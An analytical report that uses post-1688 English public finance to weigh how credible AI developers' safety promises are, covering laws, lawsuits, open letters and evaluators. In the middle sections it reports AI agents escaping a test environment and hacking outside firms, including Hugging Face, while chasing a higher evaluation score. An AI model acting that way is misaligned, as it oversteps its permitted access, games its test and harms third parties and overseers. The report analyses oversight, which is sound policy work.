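The estimate rests on only 31 observations, and its standard error of 0.30 is consistent with a total effect from a little under 1 point to a little over 3. Parliament also changed hands only a few times, so there were far fewer than 31 separate tests of the theory. The time trend matters more over the whole period, since it lowered rates by 0.10 points a year, or 4 points in four decades. Party control seems to explain some large swings around that trend, but it does not explain most of the fall.

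The scoring doesn't quite match the theory either. After 1694 the Whigs should have needed only one house to protect the Bank, so losing the second house should have frightened lenders much more than losing the first, but the regression treats the two losses as equal. From 1701 to 1708 the Whigs controlled only the Lords and the government still borrowed cheaply, which fits the theory better than it fits the scoring.

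### Why 1715 mattered

Interest rates dropped sharply after George I became king in 1714 and the Whigs won both houses. The peace of 1713 would have lowered rates under any party. Stasavage replies that rates fell below those of earlier peacetime years, but cheaper capital could account for some of the difference.

Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, studied the same question with better statistical tools. He found a lasting break in both the government's borrowing costs and the Bank's share price, and concluded that English credibility became secure only in 1715, almost three decades after the revolution. The size of the Whig majority in the Commons explained the government's credibility better than either a one-time change in 1715 or political stability regardless of which party was in charge. This is a stronger answer to the objection about peace, though the Whigs'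 rise still coincided with many other changes. It is also a problem for North and Weingast's argument, because lenders felt safest when one party faced no effective check.

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that the revolution changed few written rules but shifted authority to Parliament in practice. Parliament met every year, sat for almost twice as long as before and passed more than twice as many statutes per session. William III let it abolish the hearth tax, which had brought James II £200,000 a year, even though William suspected that those urging him to do so wanted a republic. He gave way because he most wanted to fight Louis XIV, and only the Whigs would pay for a major land war. The Tories preferred a cheap war at sea, and in 1696 they tried to destroy the Bank of England by setting up a rival.

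On this account, lenders were safe largely because the party in power needed their money for a war it badly wanted. Pincus and Robinson emphasize manufacturers and traders, whose wealth had grown quickly before 1688, more than Stasavage does. They admit that nobody has fully explained what kept the new arrangement in place.

They also complicate the evidence from 1710. Whig financiers' refusal to lend to the new Tory government set off an international financial crisis, so rates may have risen partly because lenders disliked the Tories and only partly because they feared a default. Pincus and Robinson call interest rates a "red herring" because lenders had rationed credit to the Stuarts. That is a fair objection to comparing rates before and after 1688, but a weaker one to Stasavage's comparison of one Parliament with another after the revolution, when the government was borrowing heavily.

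### Who gains when a developer keeps its word

With AI, the people who would gain most from a kept promise mostly lack any seat at all.

| Group | Gains and losses if the promise is kept | Influence over the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Safer products and a clear conscience; their shares may lose value if a release waits | Can resign or protest; hard to replace |
| Investors | Fewer ruinous accidents; less revenue during a delay | Often few votes |
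| Business customers | More dependable models; a longer wait for new ones | Can buy elsewhere |
| Insurers | Fewer claims | Can refuse cover |
| Rival developers | A chance to catch up | Their conduct can release the developer from a conditional promise |
| Politicians | Credit for preventing harm; blame if another country moves ahead | Can make the promise law |
| The public abroad | Protection from an accident | Little or none |

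Staff come closest to the Whig financiers, since developers need their skills much as William needed loans. Amodei writes that he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is a chief executive whose company benefits from this story, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

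However, staff are also part-owners. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Such wealth gives them a reason to keep releases on schedule, though it also makes resigning on principle easier. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back Altman against the wishes of a board whose duty was to the company's mission.

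Stasavage also argues that when governments often cheat their lenders, people move their money into safer assets, so by the time reform comes the lenders are few and politically weak. A developer's promises could lose their defenders in the same way. If the employees who care most about a promise leave when the company breaks it, fewer people remain to argue for the next one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

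In early 2026 the US defence department, a customer of Anthropic, wanted the company to loosen its terms. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department then designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to keep to the same limits, in a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided". Meanwhile, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

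The department attached a penalty to refusal, which raised g, the gain from giving way in the condition for keeping a promise. Anthropic held out anyway, which is better evidence of its resolve than a promise that nobody has challenged. It is much weaker evidence about a pause in training, a promise that Anthropic dropped at around the same time. Limits on surveillance and weapons also appeal to people who have never thought about runaway AI, and a company can follow them without stopping its research.

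The employees' letter was the closest thing in the dispute to a cross-issue coalition, because it joined people worried about privacy, weapons and the conduct of their own industry. It also had researchers backing a competitor's restriction. But the signers could not decide which contracts their employers pursued. Safety advocates may even have lost some allies, since the dispute set Anthropic against defence officials who might otherwise have sympathised with a company that wants to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states.

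### The call to pace the frontier

Staff organized on a larger scale in July 2026. That month OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. A week after the disclosure, employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development.

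The open letter had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported a higher total the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 in early August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI itself issued a supportive statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

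The statement gained wide support partly because it required so little of its signers. It did not call for a pause or commit them to any action, and no group would expel a signer who went on to work on the fastest possible model. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers did not agree with one another.

The statement did explain why so many people inside these companies wanted outside help. Each company, it said, was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.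 A rule that bound both to slow down would get each of them 3, which they would prefer.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

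Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", which Brewster (2026) took as his title. These executives may well have meant it. In the example, both developers sincerely prefer slowing down together, but both would still race if left alone. The endorsements therefore give outsiders evidence that the executives would accept a common rule, but very little evidence of what any of them would do without one.

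The politicians who could have supplied the rule mostly declined. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026) collects their replies from that weekend. David Sacks, who had shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told Amodei to go ahead and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Trump said whoever wins AI wins. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, disagreed and wanted the federal government to do much more, but he too ruled out a moratorium.

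Sacks had a point, because nothing prevented Anthropic from slowing down alone, and in November it delayed a training run by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome in the example, and telling each company to act for itself doesn't change that.

Sacks was less dismissive the following month, when a safety bill written by Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He objected that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold he expected most of Silicon Valley to cross eventually. Legislators could meet that objection by raising the threshold. At the end of November, Amodei published a broader outline that would require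 risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the frontier could advance. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Possible allies

Amodei has tried to link safety to foreign policy. He wants democracies to slow down together while the United States keeps its controls on exports to China. A similar link helped the Whigs much more, because anyone who wanted to fight Louis XIV needed loans, and so needed lenders to trust the government. Someone who wants to beat China to more powerful AI has no comparable need for a slowdown, and is likely to think it would help China.

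The two causes do overlap on the security of model weights. An official who worries about China has good reason to want Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its promises to protect weights, since a stolen model would directly help China. Such an official would probably still want this after a change of president. A promise to protect weights may therefore have more lasting support than a promise to delay a release, even if both matter equally to the public.

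Voters' other complaints about AI offer another possible bargain. By early September a House committee had voted 52 to 0 for a bill on who should pay for the power infrastructure that large data centres need. The bill only requires regulators to consider making the data centres pay, so the vote committed members to little. Still, Saunders thinks it shows the advantage of a cause that people can see on their household bills. According to Guggenheim, support for a moratorium on new data centres was also becoming mainstream among Democrats. A legislator who cares about electricity prices could trade votes with one who cares about dangerous models, much as Whig landowners did with financiers.

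But many of these potential allies want to stop the developers, and care little whether a company follows its own safety framework. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked it as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing. An earlier open letter calling for a similar prohibition drew more than 50,000 signers, including public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signers agreed on that one demand, but had no obligation to support each other's other demands. Amodei would struggle to join them because he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

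The companies are not united either. In July a group published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it and responded three days later with warnings about misuse and authoritarian governments. Developers who agree that the industry should slow down may still want rules that hurt each other's business.

The elections of November 2026 gave safety advocates more friends in Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected new members to want strong regulation but noted that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. This puts advocates in a much weaker position than the Whigs, who also controlled only part of the government from 1701 to 1708. The Bank of England already existed, so the Whigs needed only one house to protect it. Advocates have no comparable federal law to defend.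 To create one, they would need both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Those with a veto are better placed to protect state laws than voluntary promises. In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI urged developers to coordinate on a slower pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). If a future president asked Congress to override such laws, a coalition with a majority in one chamber could refuse, so the laws could outlast an unfriendly election.

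None of these alliances yet has the features that kept the Whigs together: a trade across several issues, a way to punish defectors, and control of a body whose consent the government needed. Safety has plenty of supporters inside the companies, but they depend heavily on particular executives staying in their jobs and not changing their minds. Musk could withdraw his support for pacing with another short statement, and a post by Altman or an essay by Amodei would not bind a successor at OpenAI or Anthropic.

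## What outsiders can take away if the promise is broken

If Altman or Amodei stops supporting a slower pace, the people who counted on that support can protest, but few of them have a reliable way to raise b, what the promiser loses in later years by breaking the promise. The English Parliament found one after 1688, when it began to limit how long the king could collect his taxes.

### Taxes that ran out

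Charles II and James II had received the customs duties for life. William III got them for six months, then another six, then for terms of one, four and five years. Cox notes that at each deadline William stood to lose more than a fifth of his revenue unless he reached a new agreement with Parliament. The Bill of Rights made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it.

An expiry date changes who has to act if a king misuses tax money. If he holds the tax for life, Parliament needs a new law to take it away, and he can refuse his assent. If the tax is about to expire, Parliament can let it lapse, and the king needs its agreement to renew it.

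Parliament also stated more often in its tax bills what the money was for, and audited the spending more often. Cox argues that both efforts would have been wasted without the short grants. Suppose Parliament votes £1 million for the navy, and auditors find a year later that the king spent £300,000 of it on a palace. Members can do little about it if he holds his taxes for life, but if his customs duties run out in four months, they can refuse to renew them until he puts the money back. Parliament's earlier laws on oversight of state finances had not stopped kings from evading its control, which fits Cox's view.

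An audit with no official penalty can still be useful, but only if someone else imposes a penalty, as when a customer drops a supplier that the audit shows to be careless.

### Punishments too costly to use

The penalty also has to be one that Parliament would really impose. Suppose a king rates the loss of his throne at 100 and the loss of a favourite minister at 5. If he thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Parliament would depose him for misspending the navy's money, his expected loss from that threat is 1. If he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would force out the minister, his expected loss is 3, so the milder punishment deters him more.

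Cutting off the king's money harmed Parliament less than deposing him, but it had a similar weakness. When an army was in the field, cutting off money could lose a war that Parliament wanted to win. The king knew this, so he could take the threat less seriously when he needed money most.

Parliament eventually settled on punishing ministers. The king had to act on advice, a particular minister had to answer for that advice, and Parliament could withhold money until a minister it objected to had left. Ministers could no longer excuse themselves by saying the king had ordered it. A courtier without office could still advise the king in private, but the king then needed a minister willing to take the blame for carrying it out. Much of this was unwritten custom, though from 1706 only ministers could propose new public spending, which made it easier to know whom to blame.

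Parliament seldom had to cut off the king's money under this system, because he could end a quarrel by replacing one minister. The threat still mattered, because without it he could have kept the minister.

### How much Parliament could cut off

Cox measures Parliament's hold over each king by what this report calls the terminable share, the part of a promiser's income that outsiders can cut off, discounted for how long they must wait to do so. The formula is

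T(1 + r)^(−n) / (P + T),

where T is the yearly income that outsiders can cut off after n years, P is the yearly income they cannot touch, and r is the discount rate.

William and Mary's total income was £2,897,777 a year, of which Cox counts £691,836 as permanent. The remaining £2,205,941 is T. If Parliament has to wait a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, the threatened loss is worth £2,205,941 ÷ 1.1, or about £2,005,400, which is 69 percent of their annual income.

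Parliament could stop only about 7 percent of James II's revenue, after discounting for delay. He had roughly £1.9 million a year, most of it for life. The exceptions were duties on wine, vinegar, tobacco and sugar, which he held for eight years, and on linens and silks, which he held for five. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, £100 that Parliament cannot stop for eight years counts as £47.

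Cox's figure for William and Mary is conservative in one respect, because Parliament at first granted the customs for only six months. Setting n to one half to reflect this would make the share about 73 percent. But the figure covers what Parliament could lawfully stop during a war with France, when stopping it would have been most dangerous. It is a better guide to how politely the king had to treat Parliament than to how likely Parliament was to cut off his funds.

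William got more tax revenue in return. Receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Cox argues that this happened because Parliament will grant more when it can soon take the grant back. War must account for some of the increase, and it may still have done so in 1700, three years after the peace, because the government had wartime debts to pay. But earlier kings had also needed money for wars, and their parliaments had sometimes granted them nothing.

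### A developer with an approval to lose

Suppose a developer earns 100, of which 20 comes from hospitals. The hospitals may use its models only while a health regulator approves them, and the regulator can withdraw approval at six months' notice. If r is 10 percent, the terminable share is 20 ÷ 1.1^0.5, or about 19 percent, which is well above James's share and far below William's.

Income from a real developer's subscribers should count towards T only if somebody can organize them, even though many can cancel within a month. Few will leave over a broken safety promise, because a subscriber who does so gives up a useful product while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. William, in contrast, faced a single Parliament that could withhold all the money at once.

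The table below shows the most the invented developer could lose under different penalties if its income is $20 billion a year. The last row assumes that the regulator withholds approval for a year.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% |
| The European Union's maximum fine | $600 million | 3% |
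| Loss of the hospital approval | $3.8 billion | 19% |

Suppose the developer could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. It would still make money even if it were certain to pay the European fine. The risk of losing the approval would deter it if it thought the chance was above about 26 percent. California would have to prove around 3,800 separate violations to cost the developer as much as losing the approval would.

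### What the statutes allow

The Californian figure comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It can change the framework, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

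A framework under SB 53 has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds and the protection of model weights, but each company decides how strict to be. A company can also weaken its commitments later, provided it explains the change within a month.

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and it sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under it.

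Both states had considered heavier penalties. Amendments cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million and added the exception for good faith, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York had started at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Its final act also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest", which seems fair for companies this size.

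The European Union's AI Act goes further. *The Next Web* reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the act also lets the Commission accept a developer's offer to reduce a large-scale risk and make it binding. The developer could then no longer revise that promise unilaterally, which is what Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

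Older laws against deceiving the public can also apply to safety promises. The US Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives people. It usually obtains an order about the company's future conduct and seeks penalties if the company breaks that order. This can take years, but the penalties can be large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, over violations of a 2012 privacy order.

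People harmed by a model may be able to sue for negligence, and other companies' promises can count against a developer that never made them. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* summarizes this argument, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. Courts judge whether a company took reasonable care partly by looking at what similar companies do. Suppose a developer releases a model without filters against hacking, and someone uses it to write a worm that shuts down a hospital. The patients' lawyers can point out that most rivals had promised such filters and used them.

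The same reasoning could weaken the patients' case if most of those rivals had since dropped their filters. But courts can find that an industry's usual practice isn't careful enough. In 1932 an American appeals court found tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried such radios. The patients' harder problems are that they can sue only after being harmed and must show that the missing filters caused the harm.

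### How officials have used these powers

In an early test of SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the allegation. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 did not allow the watchdog to take the claim to court itself.

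Officials moved faster after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

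The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a spokesman's reply that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested these claims.

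The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. One plausible reason is that the older laws allow more remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it improperly obtained and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Taking away the profits would directly reduce g, the gain from breaking a promise, however large that gain was, but it may be hard to show which profits came from careless testing.

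The maximum fine in the suit depends on how the court counts violations, because each of the two defendants can be fined up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 lost agents were one violation, the maximum would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misled person as a separate violation, and a million misled customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

Any such payment may be years away. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay $1 billion in three years, that would be worth about $750 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. To a company that expected the race to be over soon and halved the value of a dollar for each year of delay, it would be worth $125 million.

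Federal and European officials are at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. According to *The Next Web*, some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' testing. If they are right, a developer could be fined heavily over a model it sells but not over a more dangerous one it is still testing.

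The American government acted much faster with another power, export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. If those models brought in half of Anthropic's income, losing them for 19 days would have cost the company about 2.6 percent of its annual income. That loss, imposed without a trial, would have been close to the maximum European fine, and it would have grown with each further day the department kept the models off the market. Nothing else officials have done to a frontier developer comes as close to the hold Parliament had over William's taxes.

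### Someone to answer for it

The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on companies, so an executive who breaks a safety promise may lose nothing personally. Florida tried to change that in June, when its attorney general sued Altman and five OpenAI entities. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's alleged dangers to its users, and the attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). Alabama's attorney general also announced an investigation into OpenAI and Altman (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

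Holding an executive responsible is attractive for the same reason that removing a minister was attractive to Parliament. It punishes the person who made the decision while the public keeps the products it depends on. Parliament could withhold taxes to force a minister out, but OpenAI's directors had no comparable leverage when they tried to remove Altman in 2023. A regulator that could refuse to approve OpenAI's next model until a particular executive left would have been harder to resist.

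Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Amodei has had to certify Anthropic's financial reports on those terms since the company listed, but the law does not require him to certify its risk reports in the same way.

A rule for safety reports would need to punish lies and recklessness without punishing honest mistakes. Otherwise the person signing a report would have good reason to delete every statement that might later prove wrong.

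### Whether enforceable promises get thinner

Companies might respond to any of these penalties by promising less. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, the opening chapter of a later book by Cox, explains why this could leave outsiders worse off. Let p be the probability that a government cannot revise a promise alone. The promise is then worth

p · V₁ + (1 − p) · V₂,

where V₁ is what its holder can expect if the government has to follow the wording, and V₂ is what the holder can expect if the government is free to do as it likes. Suppose a precise promise to test a model has V₁ = 100 and V₂ = 20. At p = 0.5 it is worth 60. If a new law raises p to 0.95 but the company responds with a promise so vague that V₁ is only 25, the promise is worth less than 25. Cox observes that officials who must obey an empty promise can behave much like officials who can rewrite a full one.

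In England, the government's promises to repay loans became more precise as Parliament gained control over those promises. Lenders wanted the law to name the tax that would repay them, put them ahead of other claimants, and provide enough revenue to cover the whole debt. They could insist on this because they could refuse to lend if they disliked the wording. Most people whom an AI model might harm have nothing to withhold from its developer, so the developer loses little by offering them vaguer terms.

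Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests how a company can limit what it promises under a law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. The law may have had little to do with that, since Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy before SB 53 existed. Even if the compliance framework had included that promise, SB 53 would have let the company remove it as long as it explained the change.

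*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers a more hopeful answer. In its model, two developers race for a prize. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability q of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If both are careless, they keep the prize with probability 1 − q, so they do better together than if both were careful when (1 − q)s is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, this holds for any q below a third. For q between a third and about 78 percent, both would do better by being careful, but competition makes them careless.

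The proposed solution is to let each developer decide whether to promise care, and to punish only those who break that promise. This works because some developers take care only if their rival promises too, so a developer that refuses faces a careless rival, which gives it a reason to promise. In the model, this produced more care in the middle range than punishment alone did, and it left developers free to take risks that benefited both.

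But in this model, a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's winnings and harms no one outside the race. With s = 1.5, a 30 percent chance of disaster therefore counts as an acceptable risk for the sake of speed. Distant outsiders would want some duties that apply whether or not a company has promised anything, as well as penalties for broken promises.

A lawsuit filed on 12 November shows that candour can also be used against a company. Public Citizen and other nonprofits are asking a San Francisco court to block five companies from further developing the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger, *Claims Journal* reports. An executive reading the complaint may conclude that it would have been safer to warn nobody. Good-faith exceptions like the one in SB 53 are useful here, even though they also give careless companies an excuse.

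### What a government wants from the power

Export controls gave the American government a quick way to take a model off the market, but they don't tie that power to a developer's safety promises. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a developer would lose its permission for breaking a safety promise or for displeasing an official.

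If someone can cut off a large share of a company's income, that power makes the company's promise more credible only if they want the promise kept. If they want it broken, it makes a breach more likely. The government has punished Anthropic for keeping a promise: the defence department designated it a supply chain risk over its limits on surveillance and weapons.

The federal government could also weaken state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the defence department could in principle bargain away some of the law's duties. In an executive order, President Trump suggested several ways to attack state AI laws, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general objected to a similar effort by the Federal Communications Commission, according to his office's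 *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

England had a milder version of this problem. Cox notes that parliamentary audits fell sharply after 1714, once the Whigs dominated both Parliament and the ministry, and he thinks one-party rule usually has that effect. Lenders could accept fewer audits because the Whigs wanted them repaid. People worried about a dangerous model would have less reason than those lenders to accept a drop in audits if the government were on good terms with the model's developer.

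If several governments could penalize a company, enforcement would depend less on any one of them. The European Commission can act when Washington will not, and California can sue even if Congress has passed no law. Regulators in small countries have much less leverage. If a country's customers provide 0.2 percent of a developer's income, banning the developer's models costs the company almost nothing, while the country's own hospitals and businesses lose the use of them.

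## Outside bodies that carry part of the promise

Most of the English government's lenders could do little on their own, like a small country's regulator facing an AI developer. From 1694 some of them had a company, the Bank of England, which gradually came to handle much of the government's money. This is an example of delegation, in which a separate body carries out part of a promise.

### How the Bank could stop the money

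Parliament let the subscribers to the 8 percent loan of 1694 incorporate as the Bank of England and issue banknotes equal to the £1.2 million they had lent, so they could earn a second return on the same capital. It later promised to charter no rival bank that issued notes, and exempted the Bank from taxation. Payments to the government also increasingly went through the Bank. Stasavage thinks this made repayment more credible, because the Bank could withhold that money if the government stopped paying its lenders.

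The lottery loan of March 1694 cost £140,000 a year in interest. Suppose again that the duties assigned to it yield only £100,000. Without the Bank, members of Parliament who dislike new taxes can let the lenders lose £40,000 while the navy gets paid as usual. But if the Bank is holding £300,000 of other tax money and won't release it until the lenders have their interest, the sailors go unpaid too when Parliament does nothing. A landowner who would have been glad to avoid his share of a £40,000 tax may then vote for it. In Stasavage's words, deadlock now leads to "paralysis of government rather than selective default".

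Carrying out this threat would have been expensive for the Bank, because its largest asset was the government's debt, and a government that could not pay its fleet might lose the war and the throne. A milder step was to refuse new loans. In June 1710 four of the Bank's directors warned Queen Anne that credit would suffer if she dismissed more of her Whig ministers. She dismissed them anyway, and credit suffered.

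### Who could close the Bank

The Bank's control over the money gave lenders little protection if the government could cancel it just before defaulting. Stasavage argues that in an absolute monarchy a national bank may even make lenders less safe, because the king can rewrite its statute and default in a way that no court can challenge. Many eighteenth-century writers thought such banks could work only in republics or limited monarchies. They could soon point to France, where in 1716 the regent let the Scottish financier John Law open a private bank in Paris. The Crown took it over in 1718 and had it print enormous quantities of notes, which were nearly worthless by the end of 1720.

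The Bank of England could keep its privileges as long as it had a reliable ally in the Commons, the Lords or the Crown. It lost its last one in 1712, when Queen Anne created twelve Tory peers and ended the Whigs' majority in the Lords. By Stasavage's reasoning, the Tories could then have taken those privileges away, but in 1713 a Tory Parliament extended the Bank's charter to 1742.

J. Lawrence Broz and Richard Grossman offer a likely reason in *Paying for Privilege* (2004), a study of the Bank's charters up to 1844. They treat each charter as an incomplete contract. Neither side could foresee how valuable the Bank's privileges would become or when the government would next be desperate for money, so they kept renegotiating, often long before the charter was due to expire. The Bank paid for these renewals. It lent the government £400,000 without interest in 1709, helped to circulate £1.2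 million of short-term government bills for the 1713 extension, lent £1.6 million without interest in 1742, and gave £110,000 outright in 1764. Even a party that disliked the Bank had a reason to keep it, because the government could charge for the next renewal.

This weakens Stasavage's condition a little. An ally with a veto protects a separate body, but so does a government's continuing need for what that body provides. The renewals also gave the Bank a reason to keep ministers happy. Lenders could tolerate that because the government owed the Bank's shareholders money too.

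### The South Sea Company

Like the Bank, the South Sea Company of 1711 was a private company with a royal charter and a monopoly, in its case on trade with Spanish America, and the government paid it interest on a debt. But subscribers to the Bank and to the New East India Company of 1698 had volunteered new money. The South Sea Company's first shareholders were mostly the navy's unpaid creditors, who had little choice but to take shares in place of about £9 million of short-term debt.

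The government paid the company 6 percent a year, and shareholders could sell their shares, though at first for well under face value. But they could not make the government keep to the original terms. Robert Harley, the Tory minister behind the scheme, chose the first directors, whereas the Bank's shareholders elected theirs. The government's tax money also didn't pass through the company, so the company had no payments to withhold.

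A promiser can therefore set up a separate body that helps it renege. Four questions help to tell such a body from a useful one:

- Who appoints it and pays it?
- What may it see?
- May it publish without the promiser's permission?
- What can it withhold if the promiser breaks the promise?

The Bank published very little about its affairs, but this mattered less to lenders because the Bank could act. An outside evaluator, which tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, usually has no power to stop the developer, so it depends much more on being free to say what it found.

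| Evaluator | Who appoints and pays | What it may see | Publishing | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at OpenAI in 2026 | OpenAI invited it but paid no fee | About 1,300 full transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Its cooperation and its good opinion |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models with filters off and their full reasoning | Publishes its own findings, with sensitive details removed | Its cooperation and its good opinion |
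| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | What developers agree to share | The government decides | Nothing itself, but its parent department controls exports |
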